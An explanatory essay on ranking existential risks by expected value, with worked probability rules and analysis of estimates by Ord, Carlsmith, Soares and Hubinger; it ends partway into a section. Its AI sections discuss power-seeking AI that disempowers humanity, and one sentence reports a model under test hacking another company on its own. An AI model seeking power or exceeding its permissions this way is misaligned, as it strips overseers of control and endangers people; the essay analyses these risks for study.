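# Comparing existential-risk scenarios by expected value when their probabilities are conditional or compound

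## Expected value and the rules for combining probabilities

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), an early survey, lists nuclear war, engineered viruses, badly programmed superintelligence and asteroid impacts among the possible causes. Anyone who wants to reduce the danger has to decide which causes deserve attention first. People usually compare them by expected value, an average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

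Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes others that would be similarly bad. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Only premature extinction counts, because the universe will not support life for ever and humanity will eventually die out whatever it does. How much of the future's value must be at stake for a catastrophe to count as existential is open to dispute, and Greaves regards both 90% and 50% as reasonable thresholds.

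A scenario is a described way in which an existential catastrophe could come about, together with a probability and a loss. Its expected loss is the probability multiplied by the average loss if the catastrophe happens. Suppose a permanent world dictatorship has a probability of 3% and would destroy 60% of the future's value on average, while an extinction-level pandemic has a probability of 2% and would destroy all of it:

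Dictatorship: 3% × 60% = 1.8% of the future's value  
Pandemic: 2% × 100% = 2.0% of the future's value

The pandemic ranks first although it is the less likely of the two.

The probabilities in that example were given, but normally someone has to calculate them from the probabilities of simpler events. A permanent dictatorship requires a regime to arise, overcome every rival and then outlast all resistance. An extinction-level pandemic could begin with a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. The probability of a combination of events is called a compound probability. The combination may be a conjunction, in which all of the events happen, or a disjunction, in which at least one does. Four rules cover both, and the same rules apply to cards and dice.

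### What the probabilities mean

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such record exists for human extinction. Asteroid impacts are the nearest to an exception. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every half a million years. The chance that a given impact would cause human extinction is still a matter of judgement.

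The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three concepts of probability: the support that evidence gives to a claim, a person's degree of confidence in it, and a physical feature of the world, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay. Estimates of existential risk mostly use the first two. Bostrom explicitly uses "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead had to rely on what they knew at the time.

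A person's degree of belief can change while the world stays the same, and two informed people can disagree. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the probability of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, and gave both groups incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

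Some critics conclude that the numbers should stay out of public policy altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this partly on the grounds that there is no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to take a frequency. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* contains some of the best-known estimates, describes their purpose as showing "the right order of magnitude", in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. By that standard, the gap between 1.8% and 2.0% in the example above is far too small to settle a ranking.

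The criticism applies to the starting numbers, and the rules of probability do little to justify those. The rules require the numbers to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives nuclear war a 10% chance, and permanent collapse a 5% chance if the war happens, must give the two together a 0.5% chance. That person can revise either estimate, but cannot consistently keep both and also believe that the combination has a 2% chance.

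### The chain rule

Conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The notation P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A, and its definition is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6. Given that it has landed on an odd number, the probability that it landed on 1 is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

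Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(A) produces the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

With the figures for nuclear war:

P(war) = 10%, P(permanent collapse | war) = 5%  
P(war and permanent collapse) = 10% × 5% = 0.5%

The rule extends to any number of events. In *Independence*, a chapter of a probability textbook, Tsun illustrates this with three cards drawn from a shuffled pack. The chance of drawing the ace of spades, then the ten of clubs, then the four of diamonds is 1/52 × 1/51 × 1/50. The denominators shrink because each draw removes a card. Every factor is conditional on all the events before it, not only the most recent one, so the third factor here accounts for both earlier draws. The events can be taken in any order, since "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", but some orders make the conditional probabilities much easier to estimate.

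A scenario in this form is a chain of steps, each with a probability conditional on all the steps before it. Carlsmith's argument is a chain of six premises. The first is that it will be feasible to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, and the last is that humanity's disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

The chain rule holds however A and B are related, because it is just the definition of conditional probability with its terms rearranged. The two events can be unconnected, nearly always occur together or tend to prevent each other.

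### Independence, and the wrong numbers in the right rule

Two events are independent if learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. P(B | A) is then equal to P(B), and the chain rule shortens to:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Suppose that in the coming century a supervolcano has a 1% chance of erupting and a large asteroid a 0.1% chance of striking, and that neither has any bearing on the other:

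P(eruption) = 1%, P(impact) = 0.1%  
P(both) = 1% × 0.1% = 0.001%

The short form is convenient because it needs only one number for each event, but most errors come from using it. People estimate each step of a scenario separately and multiply the results, and so assume the steps are independent without deciding to.

Another of Tsun's examples shows how much this can matter. One coin lands heads 30% of the time and another 90% of the time. Someone picks one of the two at random, without knowing which, and tosses it three times. Before any toss, each of the three tosses has a 60% probability of heads, halfway between the two coins. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 21.6% for three heads, but the correct answer is 37.8%.

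The difference arises because each head is evidence about the coin. After one head, the 90% coin has become the likelier of the two, and the probability of a second head is 75%. After two heads, the probability of a third is 84%. Put those figures into the chain rule and it gives the right answer:

Unconditional numbers: 60% × 60% × 60% = 21.6%  
Conditional numbers: 60% × 75% × 84% = 37.8%

The multiplication is correct in both lines, but the first gives the wrong answer because it uses P(B) where the rule requires P(B | A). The choice of coin is a simple example of a common cause, a single condition that affects several steps at once.

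Treating dependent events as independent can also make a probability too high. The chance of drawing two aces in a row from a full pack, without replacing the first, is 4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.45%. Ignoring the missing ace gives 4/52 × 4/52, or about 0.59%.

Independence among more than two events is a stronger assumption than it looks, because the product formula has to hold for every pair, every triple and every larger group, including the whole set. For four events, that is eleven separate conditions. *The Key Probability Formulas*, a UMass Boston handout for students, makes deciding whether two events are independent the first step in finding the chance that both happen. In work on existential risk, that question deserves an explicit answer for each step in a scenario.

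### The law of total probability

Often the probability of a catastrophe depends on some background condition that may or may not hold. The law of total probability splits the calculation into cases, works out each one and adds the results. For a catastrophe X and a condition A:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The cases must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Suppose that a war between great powers has a 20% chance of breaking out this century, and that the probability of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen is 3% if it does and 0.5% if it does not:

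With war: 20% × 3% = 0.6%; without war: 80% × 0.5% = 0.4%  
P(catastrophe) = 0.6% + 0.4% = 1.0%

A plain average of 3% and 0.5% would give 1.75%, which is too high because peace is four times as likely as war in this example.

The condition can also be that a scientific argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply the law this way in *Probing the Improbable*. They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion, a figure that holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The flawed case then contributes one in a million to the overall probability, and the sound case adds almost nothing, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure.

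Ord and colleagues then give a good example of how to assume independence carefully. They call an argument sound if its background theory is adequate, the model drawn from that theory is adequate and the calculations are correct. When they multiply the probabilities of these parts, they keep the probability of an adequate model conditional on an adequate theory. They treat the correctness of the calculations as independent, because whether a calculation is correct does not depend on whether its assumptions were adequate.

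### At least one of several events

The remaining rule covers disjunctions. Adding the probabilities of two events counts the cases where both happen twice, so the overlap has to come off again:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a die landing on an odd number or a number below 4. Each event has probability 1/2, but adding the two counts 1 and 3 twice, so the probability of either event is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6.

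With three or more events the overlaps multiply, and it is easier to come at the problem from the other side. "At least one happens" is the opposite of "none happens". For independent events, the probability of none is the product of the separate probabilities of escaping each one, so:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C)) × …

Suppose humanity faces three independent risks this century, of 10%, 5% and 2%:

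P(surviving all three) = 90% × 95% × 98% = 83.8%  
P(at least one catastrophe) = 100% − 83.8% = 16.2%

Simple addition would have given 17%, which is close. As *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* explains, if two independent events each have probability p, the exact probability that at least one occurs is 2p − p², so addition overshoots by p². At 1% each, the error is a hundredth of a percentage point. At 50% each, it is 25 percentage points, and addition would imply that two tosses of a fair coin are certain to produce at least one tail.

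Dependence also matters when multiplying survival probabilities. This is another application of the chain rule, so the UMass Boston handout replaces P(not B) with P(not B | not A) when the events are linked. For two independent risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19%. If the same conditions tend to cause both catastrophes, escaping one makes escaping the other more likely. If the chance of escaping the second given escape from the first is 95%, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%.

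### Why survival is a product

The same probability rules apply to house fires and human extinction, but the quantity that matters is different. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, point out that once one existential catastrophe has happened, it "matters much less" which of the others happen as well. Ordinary losses add up. If two rivers each have a 10% chance of flooding and each flood would cost €10 million, the expected damage is €1 million plus €1 million, because a second flood costs as much as the first.

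Now replace the floods with two independent catastrophes that would each destroy the whole of humanity's future. Adding the expected losses gives 20% of the future's value, but that sum counts the same future twice in the cases where both would have happened. The true figure is 19%. What people care about is getting past every one of the risks, and for independent risks with survival probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, Elga and colleagues write the chance of that as a product:

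P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

The value of reducing one risk therefore depends on the size of the others, which affects how to divide a budget among them. The formula fits extinction best, because a lesser catastrophe leaves some of the future's value for a later one to destroy. If the first destroyed 60% of that value, the second could destroy only the remaining 40%, so it would matter much less but might still matter.

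Expected flood damage is €2 million whether the two rivers flood independently or always in the same storm, because expected losses of this kind add up regardless of how the events are linked. Dependence does, however, affect the probability of survival. The chance of surviving two 10% risks is 81% if they are independent and 90% if they can only occur together.

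## Making scenarios comparable: outcome, period and size of loss

A ranking of scenarios is meaningless if the numbers behind it measure different things, even if the rules of probability are applied correctly. One figure may be for human extinction by 2100, another for any existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and another for permanent collapse given that a nuclear war has already happened. Anyone comparing scenarios therefore has to decide which outcome counts, by what date, from which causes, and how much of the future's value it would destroy.

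### Toby Ord's list

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) cover the hundred years to 2120. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of existential risk estimates, lists them all:

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
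| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

The rows can be compared because they share an outcome and a period. The outcome is existential catastrophe of any kind, not only extinction. This is easy to miss, and Wiblin introduces the list as the chances of human extinction in the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

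Ord also dates a catastrophe, unusually, to the moment when humanity loses its last chance to prevent it, even if the deaths come much later. If warming became unstoppable in 2110 and ended civilisation in 2300, Ord would count it within his hundred years, but a forecaster who asked whether civilisation would still exist in 2120 would not.

His figures allow for the efforts people will probably make to reduce the risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his total of 1 in 6 would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring them. Two forecasters who agree about everything else could differ by a factor of two because only one of them allows for these efforts.

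### What a category includes

"Unaligned AI" could mean several things. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird lists five kinds of AI catastrophe that the 1 in 10 might cover:

- an AI system does not even try to do what its operators want
- a system tries to do what they want but makes a catastrophic mistake
- a system faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator
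- a system follows the values people believe they have, when their real values are different
- a system causes harm as a by-product of its normal work, for instance by destabilising nuclear deterrence

Ord mostly discusses the first of these, though he also mentions the threats of deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power. Aird cannot tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 covers all five or only some, and if only some, whether Ord judged the rest negligible or did not estimate them. If he left some unestimated, his total for AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

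"Other risks from human activity" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. If the category's 1 in 50 were divided evenly, each of the five would have a probability of 0.4%, four times the figure for nuclear war. At least one of them must have a probability of 0.4% or more, but the list does not show which.

A category's rank therefore depends partly on how many risks the compiler grouped into it. Merging nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage would create a category with a probability of about 0.3%, without changing the total risk. Scenarios are easier to compare when they are about equally specific.

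### Three estimates of about 10%

Ord's 1 in 10 looks similar to two later estimates, Carlsmith's revised figure and Evan Hubinger's. Carlsmith's covers AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave his in a September 2026 social media post, which CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

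| Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020), about 10% | Any existential catastrophe | 2120 | Unaligned AI, scope unclear |
| Carlsmith (2022), over 10% | Existential catastrophe through the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 2070 | Power-seeking AI |
| Hubinger (2026), over 10% | Death of all humans | 2036 | AI, with no further restriction |

An event cannot be more probable than a broader event that includes it. If AI killed everyone by 2036, that would normally also be an existential catastrophe by 2120, though Greaves allows for an exception if AI replaced humanity and went on to create comparable value. Hubinger must therefore put AI catastrophe of any kind by 2120 at more than 10%, and his figure could be far higher. Ord's 10% implies very little about the next decade, so he could consistently put Hubinger's outcome at 1%.

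Hubinger's and Carlsmith's outcomes only partly overlap. A terrorist who used AI to design a lethal pathogen could bring about Hubinger's outcome but not Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's outcome includes futures in which people survive without power. His period also runs 34 years longer.

Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put this at more than 10%. The figure most naturally means the chance that this happens, though it could strictly mean the chance that AI becomes able to do it. Financial Express pointed out in *'AI could kill all humans'* that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's official estimate. He later described the risk from today's models as low.

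The same reasoning can show when two estimates really disagree. Aird's database includes a survey taken at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where the median estimate for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 1%. Ord's estimate is only 0.1%, although it should be higher because it covers a broader outcome and a longer period, so the definitions cannot explain the gap. For AI, the survey's median was 5% for extinction by 2100, and the different definitions might fully explain why Ord's estimate is 10% for existential catastrophe by 2120.

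Some estimates differ by more than any difference in definitions could explain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one AI researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and another who thinks it is effectively zero.

### Converting one period into another

If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over t years can be converted into a probability over T years:

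P(catastrophe in T years) = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

Aird uses this conversion for estimates of total risk. The 2008 survey's median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19% over 92 years, which becomes 20.5% over a century. A 30% risk over five centuries becomes 6.9% per century.

Constant risk is a poor assumption for AI. The formula turns Hubinger's 10% per decade into 65% per century, but his post gives no reason to think every later decade would be as dangerous as the next one. Most of the danger might come in the few years when AI first overtakes human abilities. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that he did not expect a catastrophe from AI or engineered pandemics the following year, but thought one could well happen within the century.

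Even for asteroids, the long-run average can be a poor estimate of the risk in a particular century. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Ord puts the chance for the next hundred years at no more than a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the paths of the known asteroids of this size and none is on course to hit.

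It also matters when an estimate was made. In his later talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that the existential risk from climate change has fallen since he wrote *The Precipice*, partly because the worst emissions path now looks unrealistic. He thinks nuclear risk has risen. He also says that the AI scenario he had focused on no longer directly applied, because language models are not inherently agents. He still expected people to build agents from them. CBS News reported that by July 2026 an OpenAI model under test had hacked another AI company on its own. Estimates from 2020 and 2026 therefore rest on different evidence, even if they share a deadline.

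A figure may also be conditional without appearing to be. Ord estimates the risk from nuclear war at 0.1% by combining a 5% chance of a full-scale war with a 2% chance that such a war would destroy humanity's potential. Comparing that 2% with his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics would overstate the nuclear risk twentyfold.

### Expected loss, outcome by outcome

Once the probabilities refer to the same period, the losses also need a common scale. Greaves suggests a useful one, on which 100% is the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A loss can exceed 100% on this scale, because a future full of suffering could be worse than no future at all.

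A scenario can end in several ways, each with its own loss. If the outcomes do not overlap and together cover every way the scenario can end, its expected loss is a sum over them:

Expected loss = P(outcome 1) × loss 1 + P(outcome 2) × loss 2 + …

By the chain rule, the probability of each outcome is P(scenario) × P(outcome | scenario). P(scenario) is therefore a factor in every term and can be taken outside the sum:

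Expected loss = P(scenario) × [P(outcome 1 | scenario) × loss 1 + P(outcome 2 | scenario) × loss 2 + …]

The bracket is the average loss if the scenario happens, so this is the earlier definition of expected loss with the average written out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear war has a 4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and an engineered pandemic a 3% chance:

| Outcome | Loss | Nuclear war: probability | Nuclear war: expected loss | Pandemic: probability | Pandemic: expected loss |
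|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100% | 0.2% | 0.20% | 2.7% | 2.70% |
| Civilisation never returns | 90% | 0.8% | 0.72% | 0.3% | 0.27% |
| Civilisation returns, permanently diminished | 50% | 3.0% | 1.50% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | 4.0% | 2.42% | 3.0% | 2.97% |

Nuclear war is a third more likely than the pandemic, but the pandemic ranks first because its average loss is 99%, compared with about 60% for nuclear war.

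The threshold for calling a catastrophe existential can change these totals. If the threshold is 90%, the diminished recovery no longer counts, and the figure for nuclear war drops to 0.92%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a nuclear war that destroys 20% of the future's value. That war would not count as existential under either threshold, but it would add two percentage points to the expected loss from nuclear war and put nuclear war ahead of the pandemic. A ranking of existential risks can leave out such lesser losses, but a ranking of all the harm these dangers might do has to include them.

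### When probabilities alone are enough

People often skip the losses and compare probabilities. On Ord's figures, AI is then 100 times as important as nuclear war. The shortcut comes from dividing one expected loss by the other:

Ratio of expected losses = ratio of probabilities × ratio of average losses

If the average losses are equal, the last factor is 1 and the shortcut is exact. The shortcut can still give the right order when the losses differ. Suppose that every catastrophe on the list destroys at least half of the future's value and none is worse than extinction. One average loss can then be at most twice another, so a scenario that is more than twice as likely always ranks higher. If every catastrophe destroys at least 90% of the future's value, a scenario only has to be about 11% more likely.

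Most of the big gaps in Ord's list pass this test easily. Nuclear war would need an average loss more than 100 times as large as AI's to overtake it. Engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30, are only 1.67 times as likely as "other risks from human activity", at 1 in 50, and their order could easily reverse. The second group includes dystopias, some of which might be worse than extinction.

How much worse one outcome is than another depends on ethics as well as forecasts. Greaves notes that someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live will naturally regard early extinction as an enormous loss. Someone who gives much more weight to suffering than to happiness may disagree. They could accept the same probabilities and still disagree about whether extinction or dystopia is worse.

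The shortcut also compares one whole risk with another, so it doesn't show how much of each a given budget could remove.

### Lost potential or lost expected value

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and most of the literature uses similar wording. Greaves asks what "potential" means, and whether a scenario appears in a ranking can depend on the answer.

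Potential might be the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this with a world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, so humanity has lost no potential in this sense. Its expected value, however, has collapsed. Suppose the takeover has a 3% probability and the regime would destroy all of the future's value if it lasted:

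By best possible future: loss 0%, expected loss 0%  
By expected value: loss 99%, expected loss 3% × 99% = 2.97%

An extinction-level pandemic with a 2% probability would rank above the dictatorship by the first measure and below it by the second. Greaves rejects the first measure and points out that even extinction might not count under it, because a random quantum fluctuation could in principle bring humanity back.

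Ord also considers defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many scenarios are dangerous because people would not act well. Assuming ideal behaviour would exclude a permanent dictatorship, for example.

Greaves concludes that potential should be understood as expected value, and prefers to define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. The word "permanent" excludes some disasters. In one deliberately unrealistic case, a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, and then life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but it would not be permanent.

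An alternative is to define the catastrophe by the value actually lost, which nobody can know until later. Take a dictatorship with a 3% probability and a 60% chance of lasting for ever and destroying everything, and suppose that nothing is lost if it falls:

By expected value: 3% × 60% loss = 1.8%  
By actual value: (3% × 60%) × 100% loss = 1.8%

The 60% is part of the loss in the first line and part of the probability in the second. Either is correct, but using it in both places would give 1.08%. The definitions can still produce different lists of existential catastrophes. With a 90% threshold, the takeover is not an existential catastrophe by expected value, because its expected loss is only 60%, but by actual value it has a 1.8% chance of being one.

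Greaves also describes a case in which a dictatorship is already permanent but only its inner circle knows. When everyone else finds out, their estimate of the future's value will collapse, so the discovery itself looks like a catastrophe. Someone who listed both the takeover and the discovery would count the same loss twice. Greaves's solution is to ask what an event would cause, not what it would reveal, which here means attributing the loss to the takeover.

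## Building a scenario from conditional probabilities

Ord's list gives one probability for each cause, so a reader who doubts his 1 in 10 for AI cannot tell which part of his reasoning to dispute. A chain gives each step in the reasoning its own conditional probability. One of the best-known examples is in Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. Advanced systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Planning systems make and carry out plans, and strategically aware systems understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power. Below, a misaligned system is one that would seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

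| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given all earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
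| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%.

The fourth premise is that AI does a trillion dollars of damage, roughly as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith gives this a 65% chance if the first three premises are true. In that case, he argues, people are probably building misaligned systems that look tempting to deploy, so serious trouble becomes likely. Without those conditions, 65% would be a very high forecast for so much harm. The chance that all four premises are true is only 13.5%. He gives the fifth premise, the disempowerment of humanity, a 40% chance if the first four are true, because a trillion dollars of damage is still far short of disempowerment and the world might respond in time.

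A chain also shows where two people disagree. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens the argument to three premises: APS systems become feasible, aligned ones are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones, and misaligned systems go on to disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, put his own numbers on the same three premises. They appear in Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with Carlsmith's replies alongside:

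Carlsmith: 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%  
Soares: 85% × 95% × 95% = 76.7%

Soares's total is about 17 times as large. Their disagreement about when the technology will arrive accounts for a factor of only 1.3, compared with 2.7 for the difficulty of alignment and 4.8 for what misaligned systems would do once deployed.

So the last premise is the most worth debating, and Soares and Carlsmith disagree about it. Soares thinks almost any AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could also kill everyone, so humanity is unlikely to get a warning of that size. He expects people to squander any warning they do get, as he thinks they squandered COVID-19's warning about pandemics. Carlsmith replies that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the backlash would be enormous, with research bans and intense international coordination. Soares partly agrees, but thinks such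 a near miss is unlikely. Anyone can substitute their own probabilities, as superforecasters later did.

### How firm the 5% is

Carlsmith calls his estimates unstable. Multiplying his low estimates for every premise gave about 0.1%, and multiplying his high estimates gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. Six premises can produce a range as wide as 0.1% to 40% without extreme inputs, since six probabilities of 32% multiply to about 0.1% and six of 86% multiply to about 40%.

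The product is also a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe that Carlsmith has in mind. Someone might build a misaligned APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident although it did not look attractive. A system that fell short of his definition might seek power too. These cases break a premise and still end in catastrophe, so the full probability has two terms:

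P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe through the chain) + P(catastrophe some other way)

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits existential risk from AI the same way. Its first term covers outcomes reached through a civilisation-scale disaster, and its second includes a gradual, permanent loss of human power without such a disaster.

Carlsmith would raise his 5% estimate by a percentage point or two to include power-seeking scenarios that do not quite fit the premises. In his replies to Soares, he doubts that such scenarios make up as much as half of the risk, which would bring the total to about 10%. These figures exclude other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using obedient systems to seize power.

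When he raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he gave no new numbers for the premises, but modest changes would be enough. For example:

75% × 92% × 46% × 75% × 46% × 95% = 10.4%

No premise in that line has a probability more than 12 percentage points above its 2021 value. The original six numbers are out of date and are now useful only as an example of the method.

### When the early steps come true

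AI companies now compete to build systems that plan and act on their own, so a reader might want to treat the first two premises as settled. Their probabilities then become 100%, and the other four multiply to:

40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%

This is 5.1% divided by 52%. The estimate nearly doubles even though nobody has changed their mind about alignment, power-seeking or anything else in the later premises.

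Such a rise looks suspicious at first. If Carlsmith could see it coming, perhaps he should have been at 9.9% all along. In a later essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he explains why not. Today's estimate has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. On his 2021 numbers, there was a 52% chance that the first two premises would come true and a 48% chance that at least one would fail, which would have ruled this scenario out:

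52% × 9.9% + 48% × 0% = 5.1%

Someone who faces a small risk that depends on a likely event can therefore expect to become more worried before finding out whether they are safe. But nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will one day double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Carlsmith's chain had a 52% chance of rising by a factor of 1.92, which is the highest chance the rule allows for a rise that large.

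The 9.9% would be right for someone who learned only that the first two premises were true. In practice, people also learn when and how they came true. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, the remaining steps have more than 40 years to unfold before Carlsmith's deadline, but if they arrive in 2065, the steps have only five. When Carlsmith estimated the later premises in 2021, he had to average over these possibilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that early and late arrival were equally likely, and that the risk was 15% after an early arrival and 4.8% after a late one. The average is 9.9%, but someone who has seen the systems arrive early should estimate the risk at 15%.

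How the systems arrive also matters, because years of experience with real systems are evidence about how hard alignment is and how careful the companies are. That evidence could raise or lower the probabilities of premises 3 to 6, so anyone who reuses Carlsmith's chain has to estimate them again.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. They ran from an early "free-for-all" through the first state contests to a final "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 1.6% for all six. He and his team initially put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2% (Morris 2016), but Trump won it.

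Trump won the nomination, but that alone does not show that 2% was unreasonable, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on an online reference site, accepts this and criticizes the estimates for the later stages. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but traders on prediction markets put it at 75%.

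The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because the traders knew how Trump had won the early contests and Silver's 25% had to cover narrow wins as well as easy ones. But a threefold gap is still large. Silver concluded that he had "acted like a pundit" and suggested that a starting estimate of 10% to 12% would have been better (Wang 2016, *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*). Six equal stages would each need a probability of about 69% to produce 11%. Sam Wang, who ran an election-forecasting site at Princeton, thought that the data had long pointed to Trump and that Silver had gone wrong by not building a proper statistical model.

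Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, cited the forecast as an example of what he named the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a person lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He objected that this method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that go on to happen. He blamed three faults: people do not condition far enough on the earlier stages, they avoid extreme probabilities, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. He called the method "doomed" and advised against using it at all.

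### Conditioning far enough

Silver knew about conditional probability, but Yudkowsky argues that knowing the rule is not enough, because an imagined surprise changes people's minds much less than a real one. In August 2015 it was easy to suppose that Trump would win the early contests while still picturing him as the weak candidate he seemed to be then. But if he did win them, he was probably stronger than he had seemed.

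Soares argues more generally that the future usually departs from anyone's list of stages quite early. If it follows the list for even the first one or two stages, whoever drew up the list probably understood something, and the remaining stages are much more likely than they seemed at the start.

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive a person frozen after death. Yudkowsky called his calculation an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that all his probabilities were conditional. For instance, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not already collapsed. He also thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a civilisation able to do it would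 have very cheap computers. But he conceded that it is hard to take imagined news fully into account, and that this is a reason to trust such predictions less.

Carlsmith recommends finding whatever links the stages and making it a premise. If Trump's success at every stage depended on whether he was an unusually effective campaigner, a forecaster should first estimate the probability that he was, then estimate his chances in each case and combine them using the law of total probability. Carlsmith finds such links harder to identify for AI, but suggests very rapid AI progress and general human incompetence as candidates. He sees little direct connection between how hard alignment is and when APS systems arrive, although someone whose whole picture of AI is mistaken could be wrong about both. After reading Soares, he conceded that worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely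 to end in disempowerment than he had allowed, and he considered revising his 40% for the fifth premise.

### Avoiding extreme probabilities

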